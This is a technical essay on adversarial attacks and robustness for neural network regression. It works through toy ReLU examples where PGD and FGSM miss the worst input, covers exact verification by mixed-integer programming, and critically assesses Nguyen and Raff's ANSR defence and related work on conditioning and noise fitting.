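PGD is not guaranteed to find the global maximum. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) analyses an idealised version with infinitely small steps and a smooth loss. The loss never falls along the search path, and the search stops where the gradient is zero or points straight out of the ball. That point may be the global maximum, a lower peak or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

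With steps of finite size, the loss can also fall. Take a tent-shaped network with one input, f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.05), and let x = 0.02, y = 0 and ε = 0.1. The loss peaks at 0.0025 where x = 0.05, well inside the ball. FGSM jumps over the peak to 0.12, where the prediction is −0.02 and the loss is 0.0004, the same as before the attack. PGD with α = 0.025 moves to 0.045, then to 0.07, and then alternates between these two points. After 20 steps it is at 0.07, where the loss is 0.0009, although the loss at 0.045 is 0.0020. An attacker should therefore keep the worst input visited, not just the last one. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak but take longer to cross the ball.

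### A search that climbs the wrong slope

The following network has only two ReLUs and is shaped like a valley with a flat floor:

f(x) = relu(x) + 5·relu(−x − 0.06).

Let the clean input be 0.01, the target 0 and the budget 0.1, so the ball runs from −0.09 to 0.11. At the right end the prediction is 0.11 and the loss is 0.0121. At the left end the prediction is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 and the loss is 0.0225, which is the maximum. But the slope at the clean input is 1, so the loss rises to the right. FGSM reaches 0.11 in one step. PGD with α = 0.025 gets there in four, and every later step leaves the ball, so the projection returns the input to 0.11.

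A random start helps only if it lands in the right place:

| Starting point | Slope of f | Where PGD ends | Final loss | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 to −0.06 | −5 | −0.09 | 0.0225 | 15% |
| −0.06 to 0 | 0 | where it started | 0 | 30% |
| 0 to 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 55% |

A search that starts on the flat stretch never moves, because the gradient there is zero, even though the loss there is the lowest in the ball. Each random start has a 15% chance of finding the maximum, so three starts find it with probability 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, and 19 are needed to raise the probability above 95%.

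PGD isn't always the stronger attack. If the target is 0.02 instead of 0, the clean residual changes from 0.01 to −0.01, and both searches move left. FGSM jumps past the flat stretch to the maximum at −0.09, where the loss is 0.0169. PGD takes one step to −0.015, where the gradient is zero, and stays there with a loss of 0.0004. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe PGD as obviously more powerful than FGSM because it updates the input repeatedly. That is usually true of real networks, but it isn't guaranteed.

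With more features, the search is much less likely to find the worst input. Suppose a network takes 100 features, applies the valley function to each and adds the results, with every clean feature at 0.01 and the target still 0. Under an L_∞ budget of 0.1, the maximum loss is (100 × 0.15)² = 225. PGD from the clean input reaches 121. From a random start, each feature's outcome has the probabilities in the table, so the final loss is typically about 69. Even 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all end below 150. Because those results would be closely clustered with no outliers, someone who saw only them might well conclude that they were near the maximum.

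*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations, but their losses were very similar. The paper concludes that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much higher peaks, although isolated ones could exist.

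Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an exact method to check how often PGD misses errors in classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network trained and tested at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images and the exact method on 4.38%. For a network trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. These counts don't measure how far PGD's loss was below the maximum. PGD missed errors most often when the smallest successful change was close to ε, where falling slightly short of the maximum loss is enough to leave the label unchanged.

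### A whole stretch of worst inputs

In a linear model, ties for the worst input come from zero or equal weights, or from a zero residual. A ReLU network can also produce them by levelling off. Consider

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.05),

with a clean input of 0.02, a target of 0 and a budget of 0.1. The prediction is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 to 0.05, and then stays at 0.05 because the two ReLUs cancel each other's growth. The ball runs from −0.08 to 0.12, and every input from 0.05 to 0.12 gives the maximum loss of 0.0025. FGSM returns 0.12. PGD with α = 0.025 passes through 0.045 and stops at 0.07. The two attacks disagree about the input and agree about the loss, so a difference between the inputs that two attacks find is not evidence that either has failed.

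The gradient is zero along this top stretch. It is also zero from −0.08 to 0, where the loss is at its minimum, and the 40% of random starts that fall there stay there. A zero gradient alone therefore doesn't show whether the search has reached the highest loss or is stuck at the lowest.

### When the prediction is exactly right

As in the linear model, the gradient of the squared loss contains the residual as a factor, so it vanishes when the prediction is exactly right, however steep the network is. The simplest case is f(x) = |x|, which two ReLUs can compute as relu(x) + relu(−x). With a clean input of 0, a target of 0 and ε = 0.1, the loss at x is x², and the worst inputs are −0.1 and 0.1, each with a loss of 0.01. The gradient at the clean input is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD if it starts there. Replacing f with 1,000|x| raises the worst loss to 10,000, but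 both attacks still leave the input at 0, where the loss is zero.

A random start repairs this. Any starting point other than exactly 0 has a gradient that points away from the centre, so PGD ends at −0.1 or 0.1 with equal probability. A single step is enough if it follows a random change η:

x′ = Π(x + η + ε·sign(∇L(x + η))).

Mehouachi and Jabari discuss this random-start version of FGSM as a remedy for a different problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM attacks suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. In their experiments with small colour images, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack collapsed during L_∞ training. Random starts help, but less at larger perturbation budgets.

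Residuals of exactly zero do occur, for example on the training points of a model that fits its data perfectly. A tiny residual causes a milder problem. FGSM still takes its full step, because it ignores the gradient's size, but the sign of the residual determines the step's direction. A negligible prediction error can therefore send the search in whichever of the two directions increases the error less.

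### Bounds from both sides

Any input in the ball has a loss no greater than the maximum, so a successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every input at once. A Lipschitz constant K provides one, because it limits the worst loss to (|r| + Kε)². For the valley network, with a clean residual of r = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, different methods give these bounds:

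| Method | Bound on the worst loss |
|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD from the clean input | at least 0.0121 |
| PGD from a start below −0.06 | at least 0.0225 |
| Lipschitz constant relative to the clean input, K = 1.4 | at most 0.0225 |
| Interval arithmetic | at most 0.0676 |
| Lipschitz constant over all pairs in the ball, K = 5 | at most 0.2601 |

The constant for all pairs gives a bound more than ten times the true maximum, because it applies the steepest slope across the whole budget, although that slope covers only 0.03 of the budget. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately and then adds the bounds, which gives 0.11 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.26 for the prediction, although no input switches both ReLUs on. The constant relative to the clean input gives the exact answer here, but finding it required the same information about the left end that was missing from the attack.

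Upper bounds can be loose on trained networks too. For small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the true smallest change that altered the label with the distances that faster, approximate methods could certify as safe. Under L_∞, the best certified distance was less than half the true smallest change.

You and Lee derive a quadratic upper bound on a classifier's loss at a perturbed input and use it for training. The bound applies to whichever input the attack has found, so it doesn't limit the worst loss, and another input in the ball may give a higher one. For regression with the squared loss, it would add nothing, because the corresponding quadratic, r² + 2rd + d², where d is the change in the prediction, is the loss itself.

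An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, which matters most when researchers compare models. If an attack raises the loss of model A less than that of model B, A may be more stable, or its loss may be harder for the attack to maximize. A training method that creates flat stretches in the loss around the data would appear to improve stability under PGD even if the worst loss stayed the same. Tjeng and colleagues give this as a reason for exact evaluation, since other researchers had broken several published defences with stronger attacks.

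### Solving the problem exactly

Because the squared loss is convex on each linear piece, its maximum under an L_∞ budget lies at a corner of some piece. With one input, the corners are the two ends of the ball and the points where a ReLU switches. The valley network has four corners, at −0.09, −0.06, 0 and 0.11, with losses of 0.0225, 0, 0 and 0.0121, so four evaluations are enough to identify −0.09 as the worst input. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses the same idea for networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, which have 8,436 candidate corners. The number of corners grows too quickly for checking them all to work on larger networks.

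Mixed-integer programming avoids listing them all. It optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each ReLU a variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, these constraints force its output h to equal relu(z):

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ ua.

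The constraints force h = 0 when a = 0 and h = z when a = 1. The weights are constants and the on/off states are the binary variables, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out, so every constraint is linear. *FormuEvo* (2026) takes this kind of encoding as its standard starting point and uses language models to look for formulations that solve faster.

The squared loss is not linear, so for a network with one output, the solver instead finds the highest and lowest predictions in the ball. The one further from the target gives the worst loss.

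For the tent network, the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program but can overestimate the maximum. This gives a highest prediction of 0.078. The solver then splits the problem on whether the first ReLU is on or off. The prediction is at most 0 in the off branch and at most 0.05 in the on branch. The input 0.05 attains the larger bound, so 0.05 is the proven maximum. The lowest prediction is −0.02, so the worst loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. If this procedure, called branch and bound, runs out of time, the best input found still gives a lower bound on the maximum, and the unsettled branches give an upper bound.

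In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every ReLU that can switch inside the ball. ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the ball need no binary variable, and there are many of these when the budget is small. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. The search took 3.5 seconds per image on average for the classifier with about 121 ReLUs per image that might switch, and 136 seconds for the one with about 546. They also ran the search on a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, and it reached their 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images.

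Probably no fast method can find the worst input for every network. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the problem stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight, even with one hidden layer. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on delicate coincidences among the weights. The result concerns networks built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are.

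Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It runs branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors and reserves mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Some problems involved regression networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 inputs. Each problem is only to determine whether the output can leave a given range, but solving it repeatedly with different ranges narrows down the worst loss.

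A deliberately simple entrant, which tried PGD first and then a quick upper bound, found 1,007 violations, compared with the winner's 1,182. It proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, though it competed on fewer sets of problems. Some of the competition's problems contain violations designed to be difficult for PGD to find. In a separate test on image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the problems for one network.

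Even an exact solver's answer depends on its code and on rounding. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They also accepted, without penalty, counterexamples whose outputs missed the required range by up to 0.0001, because different software can compute slightly different outputs for the same network.

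## Nguyen and Raff's test of the instability explanation

Nguyen and Raff proposed that regression networks tend to learn unstable functions and that attacks succeed because of this instability. To test this, they trained several small networks with a penalty on instability and measured how much damage attacks then did.

Part of the explanation is true by definition. When the target stays fixed, an attack can raise the loss only by moving the prediction, and instability means that small input changes move the prediction a long way. In a stronger version, which could turn out to be wrong, networks respond to small input changes more strongly than the true relationship does, and attacks exploit the excess. Nguyen and Raff's defence reflects this version because it tries to penalise only the excess.

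### A penalty on output changes

They call the defence ANSR, for adversarial numerical stability regularization. In its simplest form, training minimises

(f(x) − y)² + λ × the average of (f(x) − f(x + Δ))²,

where the average runs over random changes Δ from an L_p ball, each point in the ball being equally likely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A constant function would incur no penalty, but it would fit the targets badly and so have a large first term.

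This form also penalises correct responses. If an extra square metre really adds £4,000 to the price of a house, the penalty pushes the network towards a smaller figure. Ideally, the penalty would apply only to changes larger than those of the true function. Nobody knows that function, so Nguyen and Raff estimate its variation by comparing each training point with its nearest neighbour in the training data. They set the ball's radius to the distance between the two points times a constant β, so the ball is smaller where the data are dense. The prediction can change by up to the difference between the two points' targets without penalty. A larger change incurs the full squared penalty, including for the part below that difference.

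Suppose a house sold for £470,000 and its nearest neighbour, 0.5 away in normalised features, sold for £490,000. With β = 1, the penalty samples changes of size up to 0.5 and allows the prediction to move by up to 20, in thousands of pounds. A sample that moves the prediction by 19 adds nothing to the average, while one that moves it by 21 adds 21² = 441.

The allowance divided by the radius, here 40, serves as a local Lipschitz constant. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single pair of targets. If the neighbour had also sold for £470,000, the allowance would be zero, even if prices rose steeply in other directions. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that estimating a separate constant for every point limits accuracy, especially for unusual points.

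The idea of an allowance has some theoretical support. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) shows that, for general classes of functions, part of the error under attack is unavoidable because the true function varies across the inputs the adversary can reach.

### The gradient penalty

The main rival in the experiments was a penalty that Lyu and colleagues had derived in 2015. They replaced the loss L with its tangent at the training point, which a budget of ε can raise by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Minimising the worst loss is therefore roughly the same as minimising

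L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q,

where the norm is the L_1 norm if the budget is L_∞.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs has the same effect at small budgets, with half the weight on the penalty. They also point out that the L_2 version is double backpropagation, a method from 1991. The name refers to differentiating a derivative during training. ANSR avoids this step because it only evaluates the network at sampled inputs.

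Nguyen and Raff interpret the gradient penalty as a penalty on the absolute condition number, because they first write it with the gradient of f, whose dual norm is that number. The version they tested uses the gradient of the loss, which also contains the residual r, so the penalty is 2ε|r| times the condition number and is zero at a training point with no residual. Lyu and colleagues saw this kind of dependence on the model's performance as an advantage, because it avoids unnecessary regularisation. But it also lets a regression network that fits its training data closely stay steep with almost no penalty.

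ANSR has a different weakness. It averages over the ball, while an attack looks for the worst point. For a linear function with weights w and an L_∞ ball of radius ρ, the average squared change is ρ²‖w‖₂²/3 and the largest is ρ²‖w‖₁². If all the weights have the same absolute value, the ratio of the largest to the average is three times the number of features, largely because random changes tend to cancel. This ratio is 39 for 13 features and 1,152 for 384.

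Reducing the average also reduces the worst case for a linear function, because both depend on the size of the weights, but this may not hold for a curved function. If a narrow spike occupies a thousandth of the ball, the 100 random samples that Nguyen and Raff used have about a 10% chance of hitting it. They concede that the average may not adequately cover the region where adversarial inputs lie, but suggest that it could still cover it better than a linear approximation at the centre does.

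### Six tasks and four ways of training

The experiments used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning. The targets in four of them were house prices in Boston (506 records, 13 features), the number of murders in US communities (2,215 records, 101 features), the position of a CT slice along the body (53,500 records, 384 features) and a risk score for computer programs that may be malware (107,856 records, 482 features). The fifth dataset came from a simulator of a ship's gas turbine (11,934 records, 16 features) and was used for two tasks, predicting compressor wear and predicting turbine wear. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLUs, with as many units as the dataset had features.

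Nguyen and Raff attacked each network with an L_∞ budget of 0.1, using FGSM and a PGD attack that started from the clean input and took ten steps of size 0.025. They retrained every network six times from new random weights and averaged the results.

Besides ANSR and the gradient penalty, they tested the Pseudo-Huber loss to check whether ANSR was just a crude form of outlier-resistant regression. This loss is roughly quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so outliers have less influence. They chose each defence's settings by random search to reduce the error under PGD. The table gives the mean squared error on test data before and after the PGD attack.

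| Task | No defence | ANSR | Gradient penalty | Pseudo-Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 13.2 → 37.3 | 14.4 → 43.6 |
| Crime | 1,840 → 2,010 | 252 → 287 | 1,760 → 1,910 | 295 → 354 |
| CT slices | 94 → 522 | 145 → 321 | 102 → 376 | 96 → 545 |
| Malware | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.072 → 0.157 | 0.066 → 0.287 |
| Compressor | 0.00034 → 0.0173 | 0.00031 → 0.0118 | 0.00036 → 0.0142 | 0.00035 → 0.0144 |
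| Turbine | 0.00014 → 0.0132 | 0.00016 → 0.0127 | 0.00015 → 0.0133 | 0.00013 → 0.0154 |

ANSR had the lowest attacked error on five of the six tasks. Boston is the clearest success, because the attacked error almost halved and the clean error barely changed. On CT slices, the attacked error fell by almost 40%, but the clean error rose by about half. The turbine result is inconclusive, because the 0.0005 difference between ANSR and no defence is much smaller than the variation between retrainings. On the compressor task, an attack still multiplied ANSR's error by 38, compared with 51 for the undefended network.

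Combining all three defences lowered the attacked error further, to 270 on CT slices and 0.0119 on the turbine task. On Malware, the combination produced a network that hardly responded to attacks but predicted badly, with an error of 0.181 before the attack and 0.194 after.

The gradient penalty performed best on Malware, with a weight of 2.9. This is 29 times the value given by the derivation, which is the attack budget. The risk scores lie between 0 and 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25 under any attack. ANSR's error of 0.251 is worse than this, and only the gradient penalty gave a useful model. Its true worst-case error is higher than the table suggests, because FGSM raised the error to 0.169 and PGD only to 0.157. Both attacks had the same budget, so on some inputs PGD must have missed larger errors that FGSM found with a single large step.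 One possible reason is that these networks pass their output through a sigmoid, a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, where its gradient is small.

To make the rival stronger, Nguyen and Raff searched for the gradient penalty's weight between 0.01 and 16, with every value equally likely. Less than 1% of that range lies at or below the recommended weight of 0.1, so the search would rarely have tried weights that low. This may have weakened the rival on the other tasks.

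### How much of the gain is stability?

The largest improvement was on Crime, where ANSR reduced the attacked error from 2,010 to 287. But it also reduced the clean error from 1,840 to 252, which accounts for 92% of the drop in attacked error, so most of the gain comes from a better fit. The Pseudo-Huber loss achieved almost as much without a stability penalty, and Nguyen and Raff take this as a sign that outliers matter. Yet they also cite the sevenfold drop in attacked error on Crime as evidence that ANSR handles instability better than the gradient penalty does.

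A rough correction is to compare root mean squared errors. If an attack raises this error, the root-mean-square change in the predictions must be at least as large as the rise. On Crime, the rise was about 1.9 murders without a defence and 1.1 with ANSR. The corresponding figures were 3.2 and 1.2 thousand dollars on Boston, and 13.1 and 5.9 on CT slices. These are lower limits on how far the predictions moved, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that ANSR made the networks more stable on all three tasks. It also suggests that the improvement on Crime was less than twofold and that Boston and CT slices provide better evidence.

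Nguyen and Raff also plotted how attack damage varied across the test points. With ANSR, damage was close to zero at most points on every task except Malware, and they believe this is because ANSR tackles instability directly. However, they define damage as the distance between the attacked prediction and the target, which includes the error from before the attack, so a network that fits better would also produce a plot like this.

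Nguyen and Raff could have tested the explanation more directly by reporting how far the attacks moved the predictions, or by estimating the condition numbers and local Lipschitz constants of the trained networks. Without such measurements, they infer the cause of the problem from the success of the defence. But ANSR may have worked partly by discouraging the networks from fitting outliers, or by making the loss harder for PGD to maximise.

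The comparison with the gradient penalty doesn't show that the free allowance helps, either, because ANSR also differs from the gradient penalty in sampling the whole ball, adapting the radius to each point, and penalising changes in the output instead of the loss. Nguyen and Raff don't report training networks using ANSR without the allowance, which would have isolated its effect.

### Target size and data density

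Nguyen and Raff checked two other possible explanations by plotting attack damage against a property of each test point. The first was the size of the target, since a network might make larger errors on larger numbers. They found some evidence of this trend but also exceptions. On Crime, the damage to networks trained with ANSR or Pseudo-Huber stayed about the same while the target grew a hundredfold. On Malware, damage sometimes rose and sometimes fell with the target. On CT slices, damage spiked at targets of about 27 for all the defences, and Nguyen and Raff did not explain why. They concluded that target size was not the cause.

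The second was data density, since a network might be accurate where it has seen many examples and vulnerable where it has seen few. Nguyen and Raff measured density by the distance to the nearest neighbour and found no particular relationship with damage. On the two ship tasks, the most damaging attacks occurred only in dense regions, the opposite of what the density explanation predicts. However, dense regions contain more points and so have more chances to produce an extreme value, which weakens this evidence.

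The plots make it unlikely that either property alone explains the damage across all six tasks, but they don't rule out a contribution from either, especially since Nguyen and Raff report no statistical test. If a network is steeper where targets are large or data are scarce, those properties help explain where it is unstable, so they don't really compete with instability as an explanation. Nguyen and Raff conclude that instability is "the best current explanation for ANSR's success", which is a narrower claim than saying that instability causes attacks to succeed.

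In 2024, Yu and colleagues adopted Nguyen and Raff's definition of instability and made a comparison in which differences in fit matter less. They trained regression networks with an information bottleneck, which compresses the input into an intermediate representation that keeps what is useful for the prediction. They also replaced the squared loss with one that encourages nearby inputs to have nearby predictions. On a task about appliance energy use, their method and five other bottleneck methods had root mean squared errors between 0.056 and 0.071 on clean inputs. Under FGSM, their method's error was 0.290 and the others' were between 0.385 and 0.502, a gap too large for a better fit to explain.

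Yu and colleagues report that their method was the most robust under both attacks, but on California house prices another method had a lower error under PGD (0.732, compared with 0.755 for theirs). Their comparison under attack also doesn't include a network trained with the plain squared loss and without compression, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness came from the new loss and how much from compression.

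### Layers or the whole network

Nguyen and Raff contrasted their hypothesis with an earlier one about individual layers. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which stretches some directions more than others. The condition number κ(W) is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, observed that κ(W) limits how much a layer can magnify a relative change in its input, and suggested that high values make networks vulnerable. They added a penalty that pushes W towards an orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally and so has a condition number of 1.

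In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the highest condition number of any layer from 17.6 to 3.7. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 79% to 88% at a budget of 0.1 and from 19% to 38% at 0.2, but only from 2.4% to 2.8% at 0.3. Nguyen and Raff call the improvement minor.

Another of Singh and colleagues' results counts against the hypothesis. Adversarial training raised the highest condition number to 122, yet accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 87%. If poorly conditioned layers were the main cause of vulnerability, this network should have been the most fragile. Adding their penalty to adversarial training lowered the condition number to 23 and raised the accuracy to 97.9%. This last accuracy must be too high, because accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.1 was only 96.6%, and every attack allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.3.

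A layer's condition number is a poor guide to absolute changes in its output because it ignores the overall size of the weights. For example, a matrix that multiplies every direction by 100 has a condition number of 1, but it makes every input change a hundred times larger. A matrix that multiplies the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000, but it never enlarges a change.

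Lowering the condition number can still help if the size of the matrix stays fixed, because a more even matrix then has a smaller worst case. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a penalty that compares a layer's core matrix with a perfectly conditioned one of the same size, measured by the sum of the squared stretches. If the squares of four stretches add up to 4, the largest stretch is 2 when the others are zero and 1 when all four are equal.

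Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that conditioning becomes the main problem in heavily pruned image classifiers, in which most weights are zero. Pruning makes the weight matrices smaller, which lowers the upper bound on the network's local Lipschitz constant and should make it more robust. But when they pruned very heavily, condition numbers rose sharply and robustness fell.

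Their theoretical argument is less convincing than this observation. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores by 2κ(W)‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For a single layer, 2‖W‖ is already a valid bound, and since κ(W) is never below 1, multiplying by it can only loosen the bound. Heavy pruning also reduces a network's capacity, and Feng and colleagues mention earlier work that treats capacity as crucial to robustness.

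Even accurate measurements of each layer may not show how the whole network behaves. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a condition number of 100, but together they leave the input unchanged. If the second layer also multiplied the features by 10 and 0.1, the pair would make changes to the first feature a hundred times larger. Each layer's largest multiplier is 10 in both cases, so a limit calculated by multiplying these values would be 100 for both networks.

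In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) therefore analyse the whole network, as Nguyen and Raff proposed. At a given input, they write the network as a fixed linear part plus a correction for the ReLUs. The correction depends on only a few input directions, at most one for each layer of ReLUs. A change along one of these directions can have a large effect even if the linear part is well conditioned.

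Johnson and Rim tested the directions only on a classifier of handwritten digits. Attacks succeeded on 28.0% of test images. Removing the part of each input change that lay along these directions reduced the success rate to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.4%. Training against the network's response in these directions worked as well as training with three-step PGD for L_2 budgets up to 2% of the input's length, but less well for larger budgets. They also mention related work on a regression network that predicts tsunami wave heights, in which adversarial changes had significant components along such directions.

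### Exact fitting as a source of instability

Nguyen and Raff don't explain why training would produce an unstable function. Peng and Yang identify one possible reason in their theory of models that fit noisy data too closely.

The noise determines how closely a model can fit its training data before it loses robustness. With n training points, the largest noise value is typically of the order of σ√(log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a model is allowed to miss its targets by a large enough multiple of that amount, it doesn't have to fit any of the noise, and in the theory it loses no robustness. If it is allowed to miss them by only a fixed multiple of σ, its attacked error has an additional term, which for small budgets is proportional to nε^d, where d is the number of features. This is roughly the average number of training points within the adversary's reach. Once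 that number is about one, more data no longer bring the attacked error down to zero. When it is large enough, the error grows without limit as data are added, and a model that always predicts zero would do better.

Peng and Yang also ran simulations with a single feature, where they could check a dense grid of inputs instead of relying on PGD. With 80 training points, a smooth method had an error of 0.072, and a method that passes through every training point had an error of 0.093. Under an attack with a budget of 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827. Because the two methods were almost equally accurate on clean inputs, this comparison isolates the effect of fitting the noise much better than Nguyen and Raff's results on Crime do. In another simulation, with a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the smooth method's error under attack from 0.19 to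 0.12 and raised the other method's from 1.23 to 2.25.

They found a similar effect in a neural network that predicts the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the 300 training records, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The attacked error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The attacked error was lowest after about 20 passes, and the clean error after about 30. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly found that training image classifiers beyond the lowest training loss could improve accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

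A larger network can reduce the problem in some settings. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) considers models with p parameters that fit n data points, each with d features, more closely than the noise warrants. It proves that, for a broad class of models and data, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). With 10,000 points and 100 features, this bound is about 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and about 1 for a model with a million.

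With few features, extra parameters can't help much, because the training points are too close together. If n points with d features are spread through a cube with sides of length 1, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. To follow noise of a fixed size, the function needs a slope of the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work proved a lower limit of this form for general bounded data. With 10,000 points, n^(1/d) is 100 for two features and 1.1 for 100 features. This agrees with Peng and Yang's fuel economy results, in which close fitting did less damage when the network used all seven predictors.

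Nguyen and Raff don't report training errors, so it is unclear whether the undefended networks had fitted noise. On the two ship tasks, severe attacks were concentrated in dense regions, as Peng and Yang's theory would predict, but those data came from a simulator and may contain little noise.

If the networks did fit noise, ANSR's allowance would leave some of the instability it was meant to remove unpenalized. The allowance is the difference between two noisy targets, so it is largest where the noise differs most. With β no greater than 1, a function that runs in a straight line from one noisy target to the nearest other target incurs no penalty along the way.

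## Networks with many outputs, where opposite changes do equal damage

An image colourisation network takes a black-and-white photograph and predicts the colour of every pixel. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short internal code and is trained to reconstruct the input from that code. Both are regression models with thousands of outputs, so the residual r = f(x) − y is a vector, and the squared loss is its squared length. Balda and colleagues attacked both kinds of network in 2018.

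An autoencoder's target is the clean input, but nobody can recover the true colours of a photograph from its grey levels alone. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the network's prediction is nearly right. The residual is then close to zero, so the adversary only has to move the output as far as possible.

### Replacing the network by its Jacobian

For a small input change η, the new output is roughly f(x) + Jη, where J is the Jacobian at the clean input. The loss after the attack is then

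‖r + Jη‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·Jη + ‖Jη‖²,

with all lengths in the L_2 norm. If r is zero, only the last term remains, and the adversary's problem is to

maximise ‖Jη‖ over all η with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The maximum is ε times the operator norm of J. This norm is the greatest output length that J can produce from an input change of L_p size 1, and it is also the absolute condition number of the network at x. Under the approximation, then, instability alone determines how much damage an attack of size ε can do. Any other factor must affect the damage through the residual or the curvature of the network.

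Under an L_2 budget of ε, J maps the ball of allowed input changes to an ellipsoid of output changes. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are ε times the singular values of J, and the right singular vectors are the input directions that produce those axes. The most damaging changes are ±εv₁, where v₁ is the right singular vector with the largest singular value, σ₁. Both move the output by εσ₁.

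Each column of J gives the effect of one input on all the outputs, so the most damaging attack under an L_1 budget puts the whole budget on the input with the longest column, with either sign. In a greyscale image, this changes a single pixel. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) extends the idea to an adversary who may change k inputs by up to ε each, and proves that the output then moves by at most ε times the sum of the lengths of the k longest columns. If those columns are at right angles, the square root of the sum of their squared lengths replaces the sum in this bound.

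Under an L_∞ budget, ‖Jη‖ reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube of allowed changes, because it is convex in η. Two small Jacobians, with a budget of 0.1, show how the answers differ. The first multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 1, and the second doubles both.

| Jacobian | Budget | Largest output change | Optimal input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 1) | L_1 or L_2 | 0.3 | (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) |
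| diag(3, 1) | L_∞ | 0.316 | all four corners, (±0.1, ±0.1) |
| 2I | L_1 | 0.2 | (±0.1, 0) and (0, ±0.1) |
| 2I | L_2 | 0.2 | every point on the circle of radius 0.1 |
| 2I | L_∞ | 0.283 | all four corners |

The optimal changes form a circle because the two singular values of 2I are equal, so changes of the same length do equal damage in every direction. In a larger network, if the largest singular value is repeated, every linear combination of the corresponding singular vectors with length ε is optimal. If the two largest singular values are close but not equal, changes along their singular vectors do nearly equal damage. With diag(3, 2.9), two searches could return changes at right angles whose effects differ by only about 3%.

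### Choosing the signs under L_∞

When a network has one output, the sign of each weight determines which way to change the corresponding input. With several outputs, raising an input may push one output further away and pull another back, so the best direction for each input depends on how the others change.

Suppose a network's three outputs are the differences x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and an attack moves each input up or down by ε = 0.1. An output changes by 0.2 if its two inputs move in opposite directions and stays the same if they move together. At least two of the three inputs must move in the same direction, so at most two outputs can change. The largest change in the output vector, measured by Euclidean norm, is √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.283. Six of the eight possible combinations of directions reach this maximum, so the tie includes more than one pair of opposite perturbations.

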